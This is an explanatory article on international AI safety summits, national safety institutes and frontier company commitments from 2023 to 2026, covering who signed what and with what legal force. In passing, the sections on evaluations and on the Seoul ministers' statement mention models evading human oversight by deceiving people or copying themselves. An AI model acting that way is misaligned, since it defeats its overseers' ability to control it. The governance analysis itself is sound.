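# AI laboratories and national AI safety institutes in international AI safety forums

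## Who attends international AI safety forums, and in what capacity

International AI safety forums are summits, networks and intergovernmental meetings where governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, often with the companies that build it. The current series of summits began in November 2023, when the British government invited ministers, executives and researchers to Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Government testing bodies also formed their own network, AI executives addressed the UN Security Council, and in November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed a joint declaration.

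Attendees at international AI safety forums agree to very different things, and some agree to nothing. A prime minister may sign a text, a finance minister may join the discussion by video, and an executive may give a speech. Press coverage tends to describe them all as "taking part".

### Laboratories and institutes

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In diplomacy, "frontier" takes its meaning from the joint declaration by the governments at Bletchley, which applies the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to some narrower systems that could cause harm (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Because the definition depends on the most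 advanced models of the day, a model that met it in 2023 would not meet it now, and a company that stops improving its models can fall out of the class.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. Many no longer have "safety" in their names. The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced in a US Department of Commerce statement that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute,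 now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on its web page, although the page still uses "CAISI" in places.

Araujo and colleagues found that the earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They otherwise varied a good deal. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and the Japanese one had ruled out doing its own research and development. The European Union sends its AI Office, which does much of an institute's work but also regulates the Union's AI market. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions.

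The institutes chiefly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The early British tests asked whether a model could help with a cyberattack, whether it could supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could act on its own in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could talk it out of its safeguards. The results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the test. A model with good tools and carefully written instructions may complete a task that the same model fails when a tester simply asks. Ten governments' testing bodies agreed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should state a test's purpose beforehand and use it to decide whether to measure the model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. They also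 want evaluators to report their uncertainty and to publish enough of their method for others to repeat the work.

The AI Security Institute has said that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. It has also said that it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

Companies also run evaluations, and most of their public promises depend on a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. For example, a framework might list the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would then test each new model for that ability and, if the model has it, follow the response set out in the framework, such as tightening security around the model or delaying its release. The company sets the threshold,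 usually runs the test, and decides whether the result crosses the threshold.

### Why governments want both in the room

A government that wants to make advanced AI safer has to deal with the companies that hold the models. These companies know how they trained a model and what it did in internal tests, and only they can retrain it, delay its release or switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* calls the companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models".

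A government that hears only from AI companies cannot check what they say. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave this as a reason for founding the institute: responsible action in such a new field "requires governments to develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". Institutes give officials a second opinion from people who have tested the models themselves.

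An institute's second opinion on a model depends on the goodwill of the company that made it. An institute can test a released model much as any customer can, but it normally needs the company's permission to test one before release, when the findings could still change something. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status helped institutes negotiate that access, since a company that refuses has reason to fear stricter rules later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in current AI governance, is more pessimistic about the British case because the laboratories can withdraw their cooperation at any time and nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when they do. American testing also depends on consent. CAISI works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for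 AI models' hacking powers* that the White House's framework for testing those abilities is also voluntary.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to press reports gathered in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request, and Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. By 11 October the US government had reportedly reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The brief dispute showed that a foreign institute needs the laboratory's consent to test a model and, at least in practice, the tolerance of the laboratory's home government.

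Institutes attend forums as national representatives as well as scientists, so a delegate may bring both test methods and a national negotiating position. CAISSI's published duties include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

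### The kinds of forum

Forums differ in who controls the guest list and in what a meeting can produce.

| Kind of forum | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Heads of government and ministers, with companies, researchers and civil society at the host's invitation | Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
| Technical network | Staff of national institutes | The network of institutes founded in November 2024 |
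| UN body | Member states; outsiders speak by invitation | Security Council meeting on AI, 23 September 2026 |
| Treaty organisation | States that join under a founding agreement | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), agreement signed July 2026 |
| Joint company–government declaration | Governments and companies that put their names to one text | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |

The categories partly overlap. A summit may produce one text for governments and another for companies, so "signed at the summit" can mean different things for a government representative and a company representative.

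### Signatory, participant, briefer

A signatory puts its name to a text. A participant attends. A briefer comes only to speak.

The day before the UN Security Council's meeting in September 2026, a French official announced four of the briefers, according to The Brussels Times article *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026): Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and vice-chair of an independent scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The Council's fifteen members are all states, and only they vote. Its rules of procedure allow it to invite outsiders to supply information. Executives who do so take on no obligation for themselves or their companies by speaking.

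The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among about fifty people who joined the Paris Call discussions, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States did not sign, but four American companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are among the nine companies and nine states on the list of signatories accompanying the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A company's signature does not commit its home state, and a state must turn the text into law before its own signature places any duty on its companies.

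Attendance lists overstate agreement because governments can attend a summit without signing its statement. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from over 100 countries at the Paris summit of February 2025. Fifty-eight countries signed it, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The US vice president, JD Vance, gave a speech to the delegates, but the United States then refused to sign, as did Britain, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The seniority of a government's representative is therefore a poor guide to whether that government will sign.

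Lists of signatories also need to be read with care. The AI Security Institute counts 28 signatories at Bletchley, while CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts 29 in *France's AI Action Summit*. The usual count is 28 countries plus the European Union. A longer list can mean a less demanding text. CSIS found the 2025 Paris statement the most inclusive of the first three summit declarations, but also described it as very short. The lists also don't show why a country didn't sign. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, but Britain complained that it was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

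### The ladder of commitment

Even a signature is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of text was signed. The texts these forums produce, and the laws that sometimes back them, can be ranked by legal force.

| Rung | Whom it can bind | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Nobody in law | Criticism from other signatories, the press and the public |
| Voluntary company promise | The company that makes it, by reputation only | Criticism; the promise itself has no legal penalty |
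| Code tied to a law | Companies that choose to sign | The company loses an accepted way of showing that it obeys the law, and the regulator can enforce the law itself |
| National law | Every company within its reach, whether or not it attended a forum | Fines, court orders or other penalties |
| Treaty | States that ratify it, and sometimes international organisations | Claims by the other parties, suspension of the treaty, or a case before a court or tribunal that the parties have accepted |

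Most of what laboratories have agreed to at international forums is voluntary, including the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a domestic American agreement, is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. Euronews, in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), used the phrase "morally binding" for the accord, which is not legally binding.

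Voluntary promises can still acquire some legal weight indirectly. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making such promises, and to check that they were consistent with what the companies were telling Congress and regulators and with their duties under state and local law. A company that promises one thing in public and reports another to a regulator creates evidence against itself, though the legal risk comes from those other laws and not from the promise.

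The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while those that don't sign must show this by other means. The AI Office can act against a company that breaks the Act whether or not it has signed the code.

Treaties are less useful for binding AI laboratories than their rank among international agreements suggests, because no company can be a party to one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty, for its purposes, as a written agreement between states, and a companion convention of 1986 covers agreements that include international organisations. A company is neither a state nor an international organisation. It is created under national law, and when it signs an agreement with a government, the result is ordinarily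 a contract or a political declaration. Some treaties give companies rights, such as the right to bring claims against a state that has seized their investments, but this does not make the companies parties. The Paris Call could include the names of both presidents and chief executives because it is not a treaty.

To restrain companies, a treaty has to work through states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member state must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. A chemical manufacturer answers to its national authorities, who answer to the other members. An AI treaty would need the same arrangement. A laboratory whose home country had not joined would have no new duties there, and would be subject to the treaty's rules only where it did business in a member country.

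### Timeline of the forums

The G7 group of large democracies had already started its own discussions on AI, the Hiroshima process, under Japan's presidency in 2023. The main meetings since then are these:

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, Republic of Korea.
- November 2024: first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco.
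- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris.
- December 2025: meeting of the same network, under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), San Diego.
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi.
- June 2026: G7 meeting on AI, Evian, France.
- July 2026: UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva.
- July 2026: signing of the founding agreement of WAICO, which has its seat in Shanghai.
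- 23 September 2026: UN Security Council meeting on AI, New York.
- 9 November 2026: signing of the Paris Call, a separate text from the Paris summit statement of 2025.

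## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: companies become signatories

The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit opened, but no company signed it. Less than seven months later, in Seoul, sixteen companies signed a list of promises about their own models.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* provides "voluntary guidance" for anyone building the most advanced systems, including universities and public bodies. It lists eleven actions that G7 governments "call on" developers to take. Developers should test their models for dangers and reduce the ones they find, watch for misuse after release, and publish what each model can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, publish their risk policies, and protect model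 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The remaining actions concern labels for AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and copyright.

The code's list of dangers includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under its strictest passage, developers should not build or release systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the code gives no way to measure a substantial risk and no procedure for a company that finds one.

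The G7 governments also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether developers followed the code. They turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer questions about the eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the notice above its list of reports, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. The reports therefore contain what companies are willing to write about themselves, and a reader who doubts an answer has to check it elsewhere.

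The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* describes the first round of filings, in April 2025, which included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Amazon filed that October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian developer, filed for the first time. Meta and xAI have never filed, and neither has any Chinese developer. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI, the leading French laboratory, pledged to report when the OECD launched a second version of the scheme in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Mistral was not on the list of filers on 19 November.

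By that date the list had 60 reports, but most came from organisations that are not frontier laboratories, so the total is a poor measure of how many leading laboratories take part. The Paris transport operator RATP has filed one report, and a Korean preparatory school has filed two. Japanese organisations filed 17, American ones 14 and French ones 10. All the French reports date from 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched its new version in Paris, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. Support among governments is broader. Brookings counts 57 countries and one region in the "Friends Group" that backs the Hiroshima process.

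### The Bletchley Declaration

Only governments signed the declaration of 1 November 2023. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the European Union and 28 countries:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States.
- Asia, the Middle East and Oceania: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.
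- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

New Zealand, which was on the list of confirmed guests, joined the declaration almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused them or they acted against human intentions. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies, which each country would write for itself, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

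The declaration assigns companies a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful models, and the governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline and names no company. The laboratories had made no promises, so a laboratory that published nothing would not have broken one.

### The second-day statement on testing

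On 2 November a smaller group met to discuss government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members: the European Union, ten states (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States), and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It was the first text in the summit series that both governments and laboratories supported. However, it was a chair's statement, in which Britain recorded what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged", and this is weaker than a declaration that each party signs.

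Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure that someone outside the company also tests frontier models, before and after release. Each government would be responsible for the models developed in its own country and would share the results with countries where the models would be used, if it could do so safely. Eight of the ten companies on the list had their headquarters in the United States, so most of this work would fall to the American government. Other governments kept the right to protect their own citizens from models used on their territory.

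Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, presented the result as a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and said that governments and companies would work together to test models before release. He also thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had to their models. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection among those that had agreed. The published statement does not commit any company to hand over a model, so any agreement they made about access was outside the text. It also does not specify which models governments would test, how long before release they would receive them, or what would happen if a test went badly.

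### China at Bletchley

China signed the declaration but is missing from the testing statement. Its delegate on the first day, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI technologies to be available to the public "on open source terms", according to Horsfall in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*.

Accounts differ on whether China attended the second day. Kinnard reported for the Associated Press that it did not. A day later, the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had been at a ministerial meeting on 2 November, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and Wu was not in the group photograph (Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023)). British officials declined to comment. The accounts may be compatible because the day had separate meetings. Sunak convened a small group of governments and companies,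 while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was due to lead talks among ministers. China could have joined the ministers and missed the session on testing.

The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and China may not have had the chance to accept it. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported that when reporters asked why China had not been invited to the testing talks, Sunak defended the partial invitation as part of a policy of engaging with Beijing when possible while guarding against the dangers.

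Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said the government could not protect the British public from AI while excluding one of the countries leading its development. Neither argument depends on trusting China, because a dangerous model built by a Chinese laboratory would put other countries at risk whether or not China had been at Bletchley.

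*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, drew on a workshop held before the summit by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China, because the G7 and the OECD would leave it out by default and the UN would move slowly. They expected China to accept shared rules more readily if it had helped to write them, and Chinese AI policy was still taking shape. They also thought talks would still be needed despite American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, since the limits would probably only delay China's most dangerous models.

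Opposition to China's invitation came largely from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, wrote to Sunak that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, and that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023). Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought engagement "only makes us look weak". There were also specific security concerns. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that Britain had shut Huawei out of its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email servers in 2021.

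Truss's point about compliance was weak against this declaration, which contained almost nothing a signatory could break. The security objection was stronger, though it applied more to some conversations than to others. Jonathan Berry, the government's AI minister, answered it by distinguishing safety from technology and saying the summit would not cover innovations "which we would not want to share with anybody but our allies", according to City AM's *UK minister*. That distinction is hard to maintain in testing, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack also reveals something about how to carry one out.

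Garfinkel and Heim also recorded a worry that other governments would speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room, and suggested that smaller side meetings could ease this. Britain's two-tier summit took roughly this form, and it secured China's signature on a general statement about risk. But the format also left China out when the United States and its partners discussed government testing, the most practical item on the agenda. The hope that China would feel like a co-author of the rules was therefore already fading on the second day.

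Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher policy on China, still supported inviting it. He thought China might see what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out "before the conversation has started".

### Who signed in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had agreed to. Four more joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the Paris summit.

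| Home country | Signed May 2024 | Added February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | Mistral AI | – |

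The signatories were a mixed group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were developing some of the world's most capable models. Samsung is chiefly an electronics manufacturer, Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI models run, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The British government emphasised the geographical range in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which draws attention to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates.

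Most large Chinese developers had still not signed after the additions of 2025. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list at Bletchley, and Tencent also attended the Seoul summit, but neither signed. Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign either. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes LG AI Research and SK Telecom, both South Korean companies, but neither signed. Zhipu and Inflection signed but are not on that list.

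No Japanese company signed, although Japan had led the Hiroshima process and Japanese companies would later file more OECD reports than companies from any other country. The only British laboratory on the list is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit, and eight numbered paragraphs set out what the company would do and what the framework would cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and the commitments extended the practice to companies that had never written one. The early policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already included conditions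 for halting development.

The promises cover only frontier AI, defined as at Bletchley but without the narrower systems. Read literally, the definition covers the best model in the world and its equals but excludes a model six months behind. The text assigns no one to decide which models qualify. A company such as IBM or Naver could conclude in good faith that it had built no frontier model, and most of the promises would then apply to none of its models.

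**Risk assessment.** Companies commit to assessing a model's risks before they deploy it, but to assessing them before and during training only "as appropriate". The qualification matters because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it escapes its testers' control. The assessment should also consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by a company's home government, again "as appropriate", so a company that judged outside tests unnecessary could rely entirely on its own.

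Companies will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they reduced it, and will check how close each model comes to them. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, both of which an outsider can check in a published framework. It also "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold as vague as "unacceptable harm to society" would fall short. Each company chooses its own thresholds. It should consult "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate", but the text does not prevent it from rejecting their advice or deciding whom to trust.

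The companies' strongest promise, and the easiest to misread, covers what they do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company does not have to stop. It can train the model to refuse such requests, add filters and test again, then continue only if the company itself assesses that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard would bring the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

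That last promise is not qualified by "as appropriate", and it covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that the company can judge for itself whether its safeguards work. A company that wants to release a model has a strong commercial reason to conclude that they do, and the text does not require anyone else to agree. Donelan accurately described the promises as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", but did not say who would measure the risk.

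Some signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. They can't take a model back afterward, and users can remove many of its safeguards. The text has no separate rule for such releases, and its promise of strong security applies only to "unreleased" weights.

The companies promise to be open about how they carry out their commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Some exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. But each company decides for itself what to withhold, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing the withheld material. Under the commitments, companies should still share the details with trusted actors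 such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

Companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, researchers, civil society and the public take part in assessing the company's risks, judging whether its framework is good enough and checking that it follows the framework. The words "if at all" remove most of the obligation, because a company that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so.

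Companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to assign staff and resources to it. A separate passage lists current best practices that they will follow, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

Under a further clause, the companies' approaches to all the promises "may evolve in the future", and a company that changes its approach only has to publish an update with its reasons. The text does not stop a company from raising a threshold that one of its models is about to cross, but the company would have to do so publicly, and critics could compare the old version with the new one.

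The British press release quotes only favourable reactions to the companies' promises, but several are qualified. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the promises to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the promises as a foundation for national laws. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, wanted different companies' thresholds to be compatible, which the text does not require. Two companies could therefore measure the same danger in different ways and stop at different points without breaking their promises.

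### What the governments signed in Seoul

Governments signed two texts of their own, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration at a virtual session on 21 May. Its signatories are the same ten states and the European Union that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. They gave "innovation" and "inclusivity" equal standing with safety as goals, and they "note" the companies' commitments without endorsing their content or offering to check compliance. The most practical part is the leaders' support for creating AI safety institutes, with an annexed statement of intent on cooperation between them.

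Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement the next day. The group no longer included Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, but had added Mexico and New Zealand. Eight of the 27 countries are missing from the published list of participants.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person and that China "engaged" in the safety discussions, but it gives no reason for the missing signature. Zhipu had promised to consult its home government on thresholds, where appropriate, and to share confidential details with it, yet that government had signed neither of the Seoul texts. The home governments of all the other companies that originally signed had signed at least the ministers' statement.

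The ministers in Seoul were more specific about danger than the leaders at Bletchley had been. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They were more cautious about testing. The smaller group of governments at Bletchley had accepted a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", whereas the ministers recognised a growing role in "promoting" them, and only for models that could pose severe risks.

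The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have provided a common standard for comparing the ones that companies chose for themselves. The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, while the ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" by the same date.

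## The network of national AI safety institutes, 2024–2026

In a short statement of intent annexed to the Seoul leaders' declaration, governments described a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had already set up institutes, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted. Most of the other signatories had yet to create the bodies through which they would cooperate.

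The statement assigned no specific tasks. It said that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, exchanging tests and pooling technical resources. Governments could still decide when sharing a model's details or a test was "appropriate".

### Who joined and who did not

Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members of the Network. In September 2024 the American secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the final place instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU, while France also has its own seat.

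Kenya signed the ministers' statement in Seoul but not the leaders' texts. It is the network's only African member and the only member that is not a high-income country.

The membership had not changed by July 2026. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's first meeting, and hosted a summit in February 2026, but it is not a member. Neither is China or its counterpart body, CnAISDA. The Network's founders promised to "actively engage" countries in all regions and at all levels of development. They have done this mainly by publishing their methods and inviting outsiders to meetings.

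### San Francisco, November 2024

The US commerce and state departments hosted the first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the American institute became the network's first chair. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from non-member governments took part alongside the members' technical staff, but only the members agreed to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024).

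The mission statement lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It does not include incident monitoring, which was one of the possibilities in the Seoul text. Members "may" run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, again "as appropriate", so an institute that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has no duty to tell the other nine.

Members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve a range of stakeholders. They postponed the harder task of deciding how to carry out such assessments.

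The largest sum went to research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* gives a total of more than $11 million from governments and charities. The individual pledges add up to that figure if one counts only one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million programme. The largest one-year pledge, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

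### Ten members, four kinds of body

The Network's members have little in common as organisations. Only the EU's AI Office is a regulator.

| Member | Body, parent and published size | Regulator | Testing and company agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department; A$29.9 million announced in 2025 | No | Ran and annotated joint tests |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the innovation ministry; C$50 million over five years | No | Translated and annotated joint tests |
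| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission; more than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes | Can evaluate models under the AI Act; ran joint cyber tests |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies, under the national security secretariat and the economy ministry | No | Supplied tasks and a cyber benchmark for joint tests |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the economy ministry | No | Co-led a joint test; cooperation agreement with Anthropic |
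| Kenya | Ministry responsible for information and communications | No | Wrote fraud tasks and annotated joint tests |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology agency | No | Led or co-led all three joint tests |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute under the science ministry | No | Translated, annotated and varied joint tests |
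| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department; about £100 million and dozens of researchers in 2024 | No | Tests before release by consent; agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| United States | CAISI (now CAISSI), in NIST under the commerce department; $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024 | No | Tests before release by consent; agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

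UK AISI is a testing body with its own researchers and software, and its influence in the Network comes from work that other members can use. Several joint tests used Inspect, the institute's free program for running evaluations.

CAISI is a small unit of a standards agency, but most of the leading laboratories are American and it has the widest access to them. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can test the underlying model's capabilities.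 Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Most other institutes in the Network have nothing comparable to offer in exchange.

The American delegates also have the most openly national brief. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST gave the aims of taking part as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

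The EU AI Office has a different interest in the Network's work because it may later have to decide whether a company's own testing satisfies European law. The EU's code of practice already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A company can use a testing method as part of its legal defence in the EU, even if the same method is only advisory in Singapore.

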